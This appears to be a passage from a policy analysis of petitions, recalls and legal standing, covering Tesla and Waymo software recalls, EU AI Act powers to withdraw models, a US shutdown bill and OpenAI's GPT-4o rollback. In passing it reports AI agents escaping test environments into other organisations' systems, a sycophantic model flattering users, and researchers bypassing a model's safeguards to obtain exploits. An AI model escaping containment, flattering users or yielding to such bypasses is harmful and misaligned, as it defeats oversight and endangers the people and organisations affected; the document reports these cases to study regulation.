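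The court reasoned that an agency has to choose which violations are worth its limited staff's time and which cases it can win, and that judges are badly placed to make those choices. It added that an agency that does nothing isn't coercing anybody, and that prosecutors have long had similar freedom. The presumption no longer holds if Congress has specified when the agency must act. The court left open whether judges could step in when an agency wrongly believes it has no power to act, or has abandoned its duties altogether.

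In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this reasoning to NHTSA's refusal to reopen a defect investigation. Someone who petitions NHTSA about a car therefore has a right to a reasoned answer, but normally can't have a judge review the reasons. The FTC's choice of whom to pursue has similar protection from review, and the FTC Act does not let private parties sue companies in the agency's place.

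Courts are more willing to review an agency's refusal to make a rule than its refusal to enforce one. In 1999 environmental groups and others petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, partly because it thought it lacked the power. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court decided that the agency had the power and had not given a lawful reason for refusing. The Court stressed that its review of such refusals is very deferential. The agency issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010, 11 years after the petition.

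The wording of a petition about AI could therefore determine whether a court will hear an appeal. If neurologists asked the FDA to take one chatbot off the market and it refused, a court probably could not review the decision. They would have a better chance in court if they asked for a rule covering all chatbots that give dosage advice and the FDA refused because it misread its own powers.

### Petitioning to delay a rival

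The FDA's experience with medicines shows how companies can exploit a right to petition. Before the agency approves a cheaper generic copy of a drug, the maker of the original can petition it to require more tests. Even an unsuccessful petition can benefit the maker if the FDA holds back the generic while it prepares an answer. If the original earns $1 million a day, a 100-day delay protects up to $100 million in sales for the cost of some lawyers and experts.

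In a 2017 lawsuit, the FTC accused the drug company ViroPharma of abusing the petition process to delay generic versions of Vancocin, an antibiotic for serious gut infections. The FTC said ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three court cases between 2006 and 2012. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's arguments in 2012 and approved generic versions. The FTC lost its case because the law it relied on covered only continuing or imminent violations, and ViroPharma had stopped years before. The case ended without a ruling on whether the submissions were a sham.

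In 2007, Congress tried to remove the incentive to file petitions to delay generic drugs. The FDA may no longer delay approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health, and since 2012 it has had 150 days to give a final answer. The law professor Michael Carrier and his co-author Carl Minniti found that the FDA refused 92% of the petitions filed under this procedure between 2011 and 2015. Not all of the petitions were attempts at delay, and a petitioner with a commercial motive can still be right about safety.

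American AI companies cannot use petitions to delay rivals today, because no company needs approval to release a general-purpose model. They could if Congress required approval and the authority had to answer every petition before deciding on an application. One remedy, based on the rule for generic drugs, is for officials to keep reviewing the application while they consider the petition and to pause only for a serious danger.

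### Deadlines, reasons and review

| Route | Who may use it | Time limit for an answer | Duty to give reasons for a refusal | Court review of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-defect petition | Anyone | 120 days | Yes, in public | Very unlikely |
| Petition for a vehicle safety rule | Anyone | 120 days | Yes, in public | Possible, but deferential |
| FDA citizen petition | Almost anyone | 180 days, but an interim reply is enough | Yes | Depends on the request |
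| Complaint to the FTC | Anyone | None | No | Very unlikely |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | None | None in the Act | Depends on national law |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers | None | None in the Act | Untested |
| AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | None | None in the Act | Untested |

NHTSA's record suggests that a deadline has little effect unless missing it has a consequence. American courts can compel an agency to make a decision it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but they generally cannot tell it what to decide. Lakafossis could have hired lawyers and still won only an earlier refusal. An agency can also meet some deadlines without deciding anything. The FDA must reply to Public Citizen's August petition by about 7 February 2027, but it could satisfy the rule by writing that it needs more time.

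Petitioners have gained more from regulators that must give reasons, even when their petitions failed. Clouse learned that the standard on door locks did not cover his complaint, so campaigners know what a new standard would have to include. Anyone can read NHTSA's reasons for rejecting Lakafossis' theory and judge that one of them is weak. CAIDP and EPIC asked for far more than either man, but the FTC did not have to give them any reasons.

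Court review can change the outcome, as the petition on greenhouse gases shows, but it is too slow to be the main safeguard for products that developers replace every few months. It is probably most useful for correcting an agency's mistakes about its own powers, because one ruling on that point settles many later petitions.

An AI regulator could make petitions more useful by answering them in two stages. Within a few weeks, it would decide whether the petitioner had shown enough to justify asking the developer for test results and records of similar incidents. It could decide later whether to act, and publish its reasons. Requesting data early would help most with chatbots, because petitioners cannot see other users' logs.

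The regulator would also have to handle a large number of petitions. People can use AI to write thousands of plausible petitions in an afternoon, and an agency that had to answer each one separately would soon fall as far behind as NHTSA. The regulator could publish one answer to all petitions about the same fault. It could also ask petitioners for conversations that its staff can reproduce, which a patient with a worrying transcript could easily provide.

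## Recalls of self-driving software

NHTSA can also investigate a vehicle without a petition. It opened its cases on Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's driverless taxis after its staff identified crashes or read news coverage, and both companies later recalled their software. These two recalls are the best evidence so far of how recalls work for AI, because no federal agency had approved either product and NHTSA has published both the companies' accounts of what went wrong and its own doubts about the repairs.

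American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and can then start selling them. Some states, including California, also require a permit for driverless services. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable standard, and did not have to wait for NHTSA to check. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, partly to find out how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to such a car.

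### From first report to recall query

NHTSA learns of possible defects from drivers' complaints, petitions, news reports and the crash reports that makers of automated driving systems must file. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told NHTSA the same day.

If a report looks serious, staff open a preliminary evaluation, in which they look for similar incidents and send questions to the maker. They may then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which they test vehicles, compare them with other makers' cars and study the crashes more closely. They can close the case at either stage.

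A maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it must first hear the maker's objections and make a formal finding, and the maker can then challenge the order in court. Usually, though, NHTSA staff tell the maker what they have found, and the maker files a "voluntary" recall to avoid a formal finding. The maker writes the description of the defect and chooses the remedy, which NHTSA does not have to approve in advance. If the problem seems to continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate, and may then press for a new or wider recall.

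| Step | Tesla Autopilot | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation opened | 13 August 2021 | 17 October 2025 |
| Engineering analysis opened | 8 June 2022 | None |
| Recall filed | 12 December 2023 | 10 December 2025 |
| Update installed | About 90% of cars by May 2024 | All cars by 17 November 2025 |
| Recall query opened | 25 April 2024 | 6 November 2026 |

### Tesla Autopilot

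Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began its investigation with 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flares, cones or emergency lights. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021).

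The investigation later widened to other kinds of crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed it, covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. Staff set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 crashes caused 14 deaths and 54 injuries. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left a road that was wet or otherwise slippery.

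NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did so much of the driving that people trusted it too much, and that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak. The crash counts support this conclusion, but finding out whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it would require comparing crashes per mile in similar conditions.

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes meetings between October and December 2023 at which NHTSA made clear that it expected a voluntary recall. Tesla agreed to one "in the interest of resolving" the investigation and recalled 2,031,220 cars. The software update enlarged the warnings on some models, made the attention checks stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed the checks.

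Tesla sent the update over the air, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. The update had reached 1.82 million cars by the first progress report in May 2024 and almost 99% of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But over-the-air delivery shortened only the last part of the response time, since the recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation.

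NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. It had found 20 crashes, spread across all three types, in cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, also reports tests in which staff obscured the camera that watches the driver. They could not identify any difference in when the warnings began between the updated and older software.

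Parts of the remedy were also optional. One new setting let drivers turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, so that accidentally cancelling the steering would also cancel the cruise control and slow the car noticeably. On cars already sold, this setting was off unless the owner turned it on, and a driver could turn it off again, even while driving. After the recall, Tesla adjusted one of the stricter attention checks. It also released separate updates meant to prevent skidding on wet roads and some high-speed crashes in turning lanes. NHTSA asked why these updates were not part of the recall.

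Twenty crashes alone do not show that the update failed, because the updated cars may have driven a very large distance safely. NHTSA therefore asked for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the update. Even with those figures, the effect would be hard to measure, since the update was meant to change how drivers behave. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told the Associated Press that drivers can face the road and still "be a million miles away" in their heads (Fortune, 2024). If she is right, a camera that checks where drivers are looking will miss some who are not paying attention.

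NHTSA had not announced a result by early December 2026, so the query appears to still be open. It has lasted more than 31 months, longer than the agency took to obtain the recall.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened its evaluation based on one news report. The agency's staff thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

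Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could now classify it as blocking the bus. An older feature, designed to keep cars from obstructing buses, would then make the car drive on. That feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

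In October, Waymo's engineers found what had caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, two days after NHTSA had sent questions about incidents in Texas. By then every affected car had the new software, and Waymo had no other owners to notify because it owned them all. The recall mainly put the fault and the repair on the public record. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions.

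The school district in Austin was already complaining that the fix did not work. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a 20 November memo in which the district's lawyer listed five violations since Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations over the school year.

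One of the January violations had a different cause, a mistake by a remote assistant. On the morning of the 12th, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and asked an assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo's behavior looked like the failure that the company had recalled its cars for, but the software had correctly stopped for the bus.

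On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing its software fix. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

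The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence against the fix than it first appears, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas NHTSA had almost a year after the fix to learn of more incidents. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 12 in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. The real numbers may be quite different, and a proper comparison would also have to allow for school holidays and how many buses the cars met. But the fix clearly didn't end the violations, although parents had reason to think it would.

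### Why software repairs are hard to verify

When a carmaker replaces a faulty airbag, a mechanic can see that the new part is in place, and engineers can test identical parts in a laboratory. With a software recall, the company can confirm within seconds that a car has the new version, but this does not show that the new version behaves properly. That is especially hard to check if the software learned much of its behaviour from driving data, because engineers cannot read through a trained model to find and delete the tendency to pass school buses. They have to observe what the car does in many situations.

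Testing is slow when mistakes are rare. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, the chance that it makes no mistake in *n* independent encounters is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% after about 3,000 encounters. A company would therefore need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. Replaying recorded encounters in a simulator saves time and is a good way to check that the car no longer repeats its old mistakes, but the simulator may not reproduce an unusual junction or a confused remote assistant.

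The result also applies only to the version tested. The fault in Waymo's software began when an update to one part changed how an older feature behaved. A later update could undo the repair in the same way, so the school-bus tests would have to be repeated for every release.

The company and the public may also disagree about what the repair was supposed to achieve. Waymo's filing describes one error, in which the car moves off because its software classifies it as blocking the bus. Fixing that error would complete the repair as Waymo defined it, but an Austin parent wants the cars to stop passing school buses, whatever the cause. NHTSA's query sensibly covers both the adequacy of the remedy and the causes of the later incidents, because a regulator that looked only for the original error could declare the problem solved while cars were still passing buses.

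Regulators can sometimes judge a fix by whether complaints fall. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into Teslas that braked unexpectedly, citing the low hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released an update in early 2022. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) reports that NHTSA had about 300 complaints when it opened the case, but received only 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The fall is encouraging, although owners may also have become used to the braking or tired of reporting it. Counting complaints works best for common, noticeable faults, and would be a poor way to check a fix for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 encounters and might kill a child.

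A restriction on where a car drives is much easier to verify than a change in how it drives. When Waymo recalled cars in 2026 because they might drive into standing water on faster roads, it had no final repair ready, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones. The Austin school district wanted a similar restriction that would keep the cars off the road at school bus times. Passengers would have lost service for several hours a day, but the district would not have had to rely on a fix that nobody outside Waymo could check.

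### Are frequent recalls a good sign?

Waymo presents its recalls as evidence of high standards. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He added that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better." On this view, the small recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones show that the company is finding faults before they hurt many people.

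The school-bus case partly supports him. Waymo had a fix on every car eight weeks after the first known incident, and reported no collisions. Tesla's recall came almost six years after the earliest crash on NHTSA's original list. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla, because passing a stopped school bus is plainly illegal, whereas Tesla could argue that inattentive drivers were to blame for its crashes. Waymo also owns its cars and monitors them continuously, so it could notice a rise in incidents and trace it to a release. A company that sells cars to the public has less control over how people use them.

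According to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026), Waymo has also argued that recall procedures do not suit software that a company improves continuously. It has a point about the paperwork, since the recall did not make any car safer than it had been on 17 November. But the filing gave Austin's officials the cause, the dates and the exact software releases involved, which they could compare with their own bus videos. A routine update would not have given them this information, or given NHTSA a stated remedy to hold Waymo to a year later.

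The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, though, because, as with medical devices, it depends partly on how hard people look for faults and which updates count as recalls. Better measures are the time from the first incident to a working fix and whether the same behaviour returns. Waymo did well on time if the November update worked, which NHTSA's query may establish.

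## Withdrawing a general-purpose AI model

Waymo recalled its software under a law written for vehicles. The EU's AI Act contains the nearest equivalent for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) to restrict, withdraw or recall it. By early December the Commission had mentioned this power in public but had not used it.

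### From a first question to a recall

The European Commission's guidance on its enforcement powers calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and providers a "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, which must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when. If the answers don't show whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can examine the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also examine a model to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with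 more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of them.

Evaluators can get far more access to a model than customers have. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July, the Commission can ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to all the access that the provider's employees have. If evaluators used only the public chatbot to test whether a model could help criminals break into hospital networks, they would mostly learn how often its safeguards make it refuse. With employees' access, they could test the model without the safeguards and measure what it can do. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging the evaluators' sessions, so that the provider cannot prepare the model for their questions.

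The regulation sets no standard deadline for granting access. Each decision sets its own, and the provider must comply "without undue delay".

The Commission can then request measures under Article 93. It may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments, such as testing its agents only on computers without an internet connection. The Commission can make these commitments binding and take no further action. Otherwise it can ask the provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

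Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the Commission can ask for the milder step of reducing a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A court would probably still expect strong evidence before a recall, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

The Commission's power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses a measure, denies access to a model or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from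 the conduct to impose a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The regulation also lets the Commission order, rather than just request, interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission would need prima facie evidence that the provider has broken the Act, but would not have to open proceedings for a fine first. However, Articles 92 and 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power that the Act does not contain.

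| Power | Main condition | What the Commission can obtain | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A need to check compliance | Documents and answers | More than 30 companies since 24 August |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information, or a possible systemic risk | Access to the model, up to the level employees have | None |
| Request for measures | Necessary and appropriate | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
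| Interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market | None |
| Fine | A deliberate or negligent breach or refusal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### What a recall would mean for a hosted model

Most people use a model that runs on computers the provider owns or rents, so they have no copy to send back. Article 3 of the Act allows for this by defining a recall as any measure aimed at returning an AI system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as ChatGPT. Article 93 concerns the models inside those products, so the Commission would have to apply the definitions by analogy.

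For a hosted model, a withdrawal would presumably mean taking on no new European customers, and a recall would mean also cutting off the existing ones. The definition does not require the provider to delete the model. Since Article 93 is about the EU market, the provider could probably keep selling the model elsewhere and using it internally.

Withdrawing a general-purpose AI model from the European market would be enough to protect Europeans from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It would do much less to protect them from an AI agent that breaks into computer systems, because an agent running on a server in California can attack a company in Lyon even if nobody in France can subscribe to it.

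### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office's first requests, in August, were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of the most capable models received additional questions about how they handle systemic risks, according to Mätzler. On 1 September the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that most of the requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

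Both companies had disclosed incidents during the summer in which AI agents escaped from test environments and got into other organisations' computer systems. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thinks this is the first time the Commission has raised a recall over specific incidents, but still considers one unlikely.

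A power to recall models is of little use against dangers the regulator doesn't know about, so the duty to report incidents matters as much as the sanctions. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an incident in May, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Outside researchers published details of the incident in September.

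In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, revealed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

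Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As far as is publicly known, the EU has not restricted any model under these powers.

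Several advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and AI researchers have urged EU leaders to use the powers fully, including by removing models from the market. Four months is short compared with the 28 months NHTSA took to obtain Tesla's Autopilot recall, but AI companies replace their models much faster than drivers replace their cars.

It is also unclear how far the powers reach. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. The Commission holds that providers of the most capable models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built on ideas such as "placing on the market". The Commission seems to have the better argument about the duty to manage risks, because a danger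 that begins in training has to be managed before release. Gori's point is stronger against a recall, because a company cannot withdraw a model that it never placed on the market. For such incidents, binding commitments about how a company runs its tests would probably be more useful than a recall.

### An American shutdown without a recall law

No American agency has a general power to recall an AI model. The FDA and NHTSA can act only on the products they regulate, and the Senate proposal would let the government block the release of unsafe models rather than recall them. In June 2026, however, the US government indirectly caused a company to take two models offline.

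The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the government learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

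A government with a legal basis for acting can therefore get a hosted model switched off quickly. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they would not help against a chatbot that endangers American patients.

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control over a model, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut the model down or limit it in some other way. Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working shutdown mechanism and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

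Roll Call describes few limits on this power. The department could act only in an emergency, and it could choose a restriction milder than a shutdown. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Narrow rules could limit the power to agents that have escaped their developer's control, while loose ones could let officials shut down a model for reasons largely unrelated to safety. A company could presumably challenge an order in court under general administrative law, but with a penalty of $20 million a day, it would probably have to comply while it did so.

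Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

The technical part of withdrawing a hosted model can be very fast. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

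No authority had ordered the rollback. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI took about four days to respond, and spent most of that time noticing the fault and deciding what to do.

This case was easier than most. Millions of people could see the flattery in their own conversations, so the problem was quick to detect, and OpenAI could return to an earlier version without the worst of the fault. A rollback would not fix a weakness that every version shares, and bad advice about epilepsy drugs may well be one. The company would then have to block the topic, retrain the model or take it offline.

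Removing a model altogether can also upset the people who rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

### Products built on the model, and copies

Other companies' products may fail when a provider switches off a model. If a German firm built a hospital triage assistant on another company's model, the assistant would stop working as soon as the provider switched that model off. The firm could connect the assistant to a different model, but the new model might rank the same patients differently, so the firm would have to test the assistant again before a hospital could trust it. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, the replacement could also count as a substantial change that requires a new conformity assessment.

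Cornelißen advises developers to write software that lets them change models by altering a setting, and to rehearse a switch to a second provider. This advice is sensible, but it protects the service better than the patients, because a rehearsal will not reveal every way the substitute behaves differently. A regulator could reduce the damage by giving customers notice before a recall takes effect, but each day of notice would prolong the danger.

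Switching off a model does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has copied a company's files or changed its passwords, the company still has to repair the damage.

A recall of an open-weight model can stop further official distribution but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. The provider can take down its download page and shut off any version it hosts. Anyone who has the weights can still run them offline on a private computer and pass them on, and the provider usually does not know who has copies. Fining the provider for failing to recover them would punish it for something it cannot do.

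Authorities can still act against companies that sell products containing a copy, which would cut off many ordinary users. This would work fairly well against a fault that harms people by accident, because a clinic does not want to keep a dangerous triage tool, but badly against deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants a model for hacking will ignore a recall notice. Theft of a closed model's weights would create the same problem.

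### Is the power too drastic to use?

A company may not fear a recall if it thinks the Commission would never dare to order one. A popular model may be part of the software that thousands of European hospitals, banks and small firms use, and officials who switched it off would get the blame for the failures that followed. The threat becomes less credible as more European businesses depend on a model, although faults in widely used models could also do the most harm. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who study regulation, argued more generally in 1992 that an agency whose only sanction is to take away a company's licence will seldom use it, and that companies will know this.

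Their answer was to give agencies a range of sanctions, so they can start with a mild one and escalate if a company doesn't cooperate. The AI Act allows this. Restricting a model could mean removing one feature, limiting access to certain customers or going back to an earlier version. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might cut a model's access to the internet until its provider fixes a safety problem. Customers could still use it to summarise documents, but it could not break into websites. Like Waymo's limits on where its cars drive, this restriction would also be easier to check than a promise of better behaviour.

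The reply is convincing if the provider can carry out the smaller measure. The American export controls were written as a partial restriction but became a total one because Anthropic could not tell its users apart. If the Commission wants to rely on partial steps, it should find out in advance whether providers can disable individual features, separate European customers from others and restore an older version that still works. The House bill would require developers to prepare for a shutdown, the measure a government is least likely to want.

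Partial steps are also easier to get around. Pandit warns that a provider can announce that it has shut down the model in question and switched to another, just as a developer could escape an opposition by releasing an update. Commitments that bind the provider across versions would prevent this. For example, the Commission could make a company keep all its agents offline during risky tests, whichever model they run on, and reopen the case if the company broke that commitment.

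## Who may challenge, and who has reason to

The European Commission can investigate an AI model without waiting for a complaint, but most challenges depend on an outsider to start them. The outsider needs both standing (the right to bring the challenge) and a reason to spend the time and money, and many people have only one of these.

### Injury, cause and remedy

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". A person who sues must therefore show that they have suffered or will probably suffer a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. Bowen Wan's parents could meet this test because they lost a daughter, allege that ChatGPT's advice killed her, and could receive damages.

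In the Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the right to sue depended on whether the harm was "concrete". TransUnion, a credit agency, sold a service that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car, saying he was on a "terrorist list". He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

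The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members had standing on the main claim, that TransUnion had been careless about accuracy. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses during the seven months in question. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert in their files but had not proved that anyone outside the company saw it. The majority compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

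The 6,332 people replied that TransUnion could have sent out the alerts at any time. The Court answered with the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him for damages if he hits her car, but not if she gets home safely. A person can still ask for an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm, if the risk is imminent and substantial.

Someone who received dangerous dosage advice from a chatbot but ignored it would probably have no claim for damages. An injunction would also be hard to get, because a patient who knows the advice is dangerous is unlikely to follow it. Patients who don't know are in more danger, but they have no reason to go to court.

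Congress cannot solve this problem by giving everyone a right to sue. The Supreme Court imagined a law that let any American collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution law anywhere in the country, and said that people the pollution had not harmed still could not sue in federal court. A law that offered every citizen $100 from a developer that skipped a required safety test would presumably fail for the same reason. State courts are not bound by Article III, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a note on the case, the law firm BCLP expects that some suits without a real-world injury may move there.

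### Challenging an approval

People who object to an approval face a further difficulty, because the authority is regulating someone else. In 2016 and 2021 the FDA relaxed its restrictions on mifepristone, an abortion drug. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued, although they neither prescribed nor used the drug. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

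The doctors argued that patients with complications would take up their time and might force them to violate their consciences. The Court replied that federal law already let them refuse to take part in abortions, and that the link to their other claimed harms was too speculative. By the doctors' reasoning, an emergency physician could sue over a higher speed limit. The associations pointed to the money they had spent on studies and on petitions to the FDA, but an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" and must show an injury to its own work. An epilepsy charity could probably sue a developer that supplied its helpline with a faulty chatbot, but not one whose chatbot it only campaigned against.

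Rivals and customers are better placed to sue. The Supreme Court listed both among those who may suffer financial injury when a business is regulated too loosely. If an American authority approved a medical chatbot, a company with a competing product might therefore be able to contest the approval in court, but neurologists worried about patients could not.

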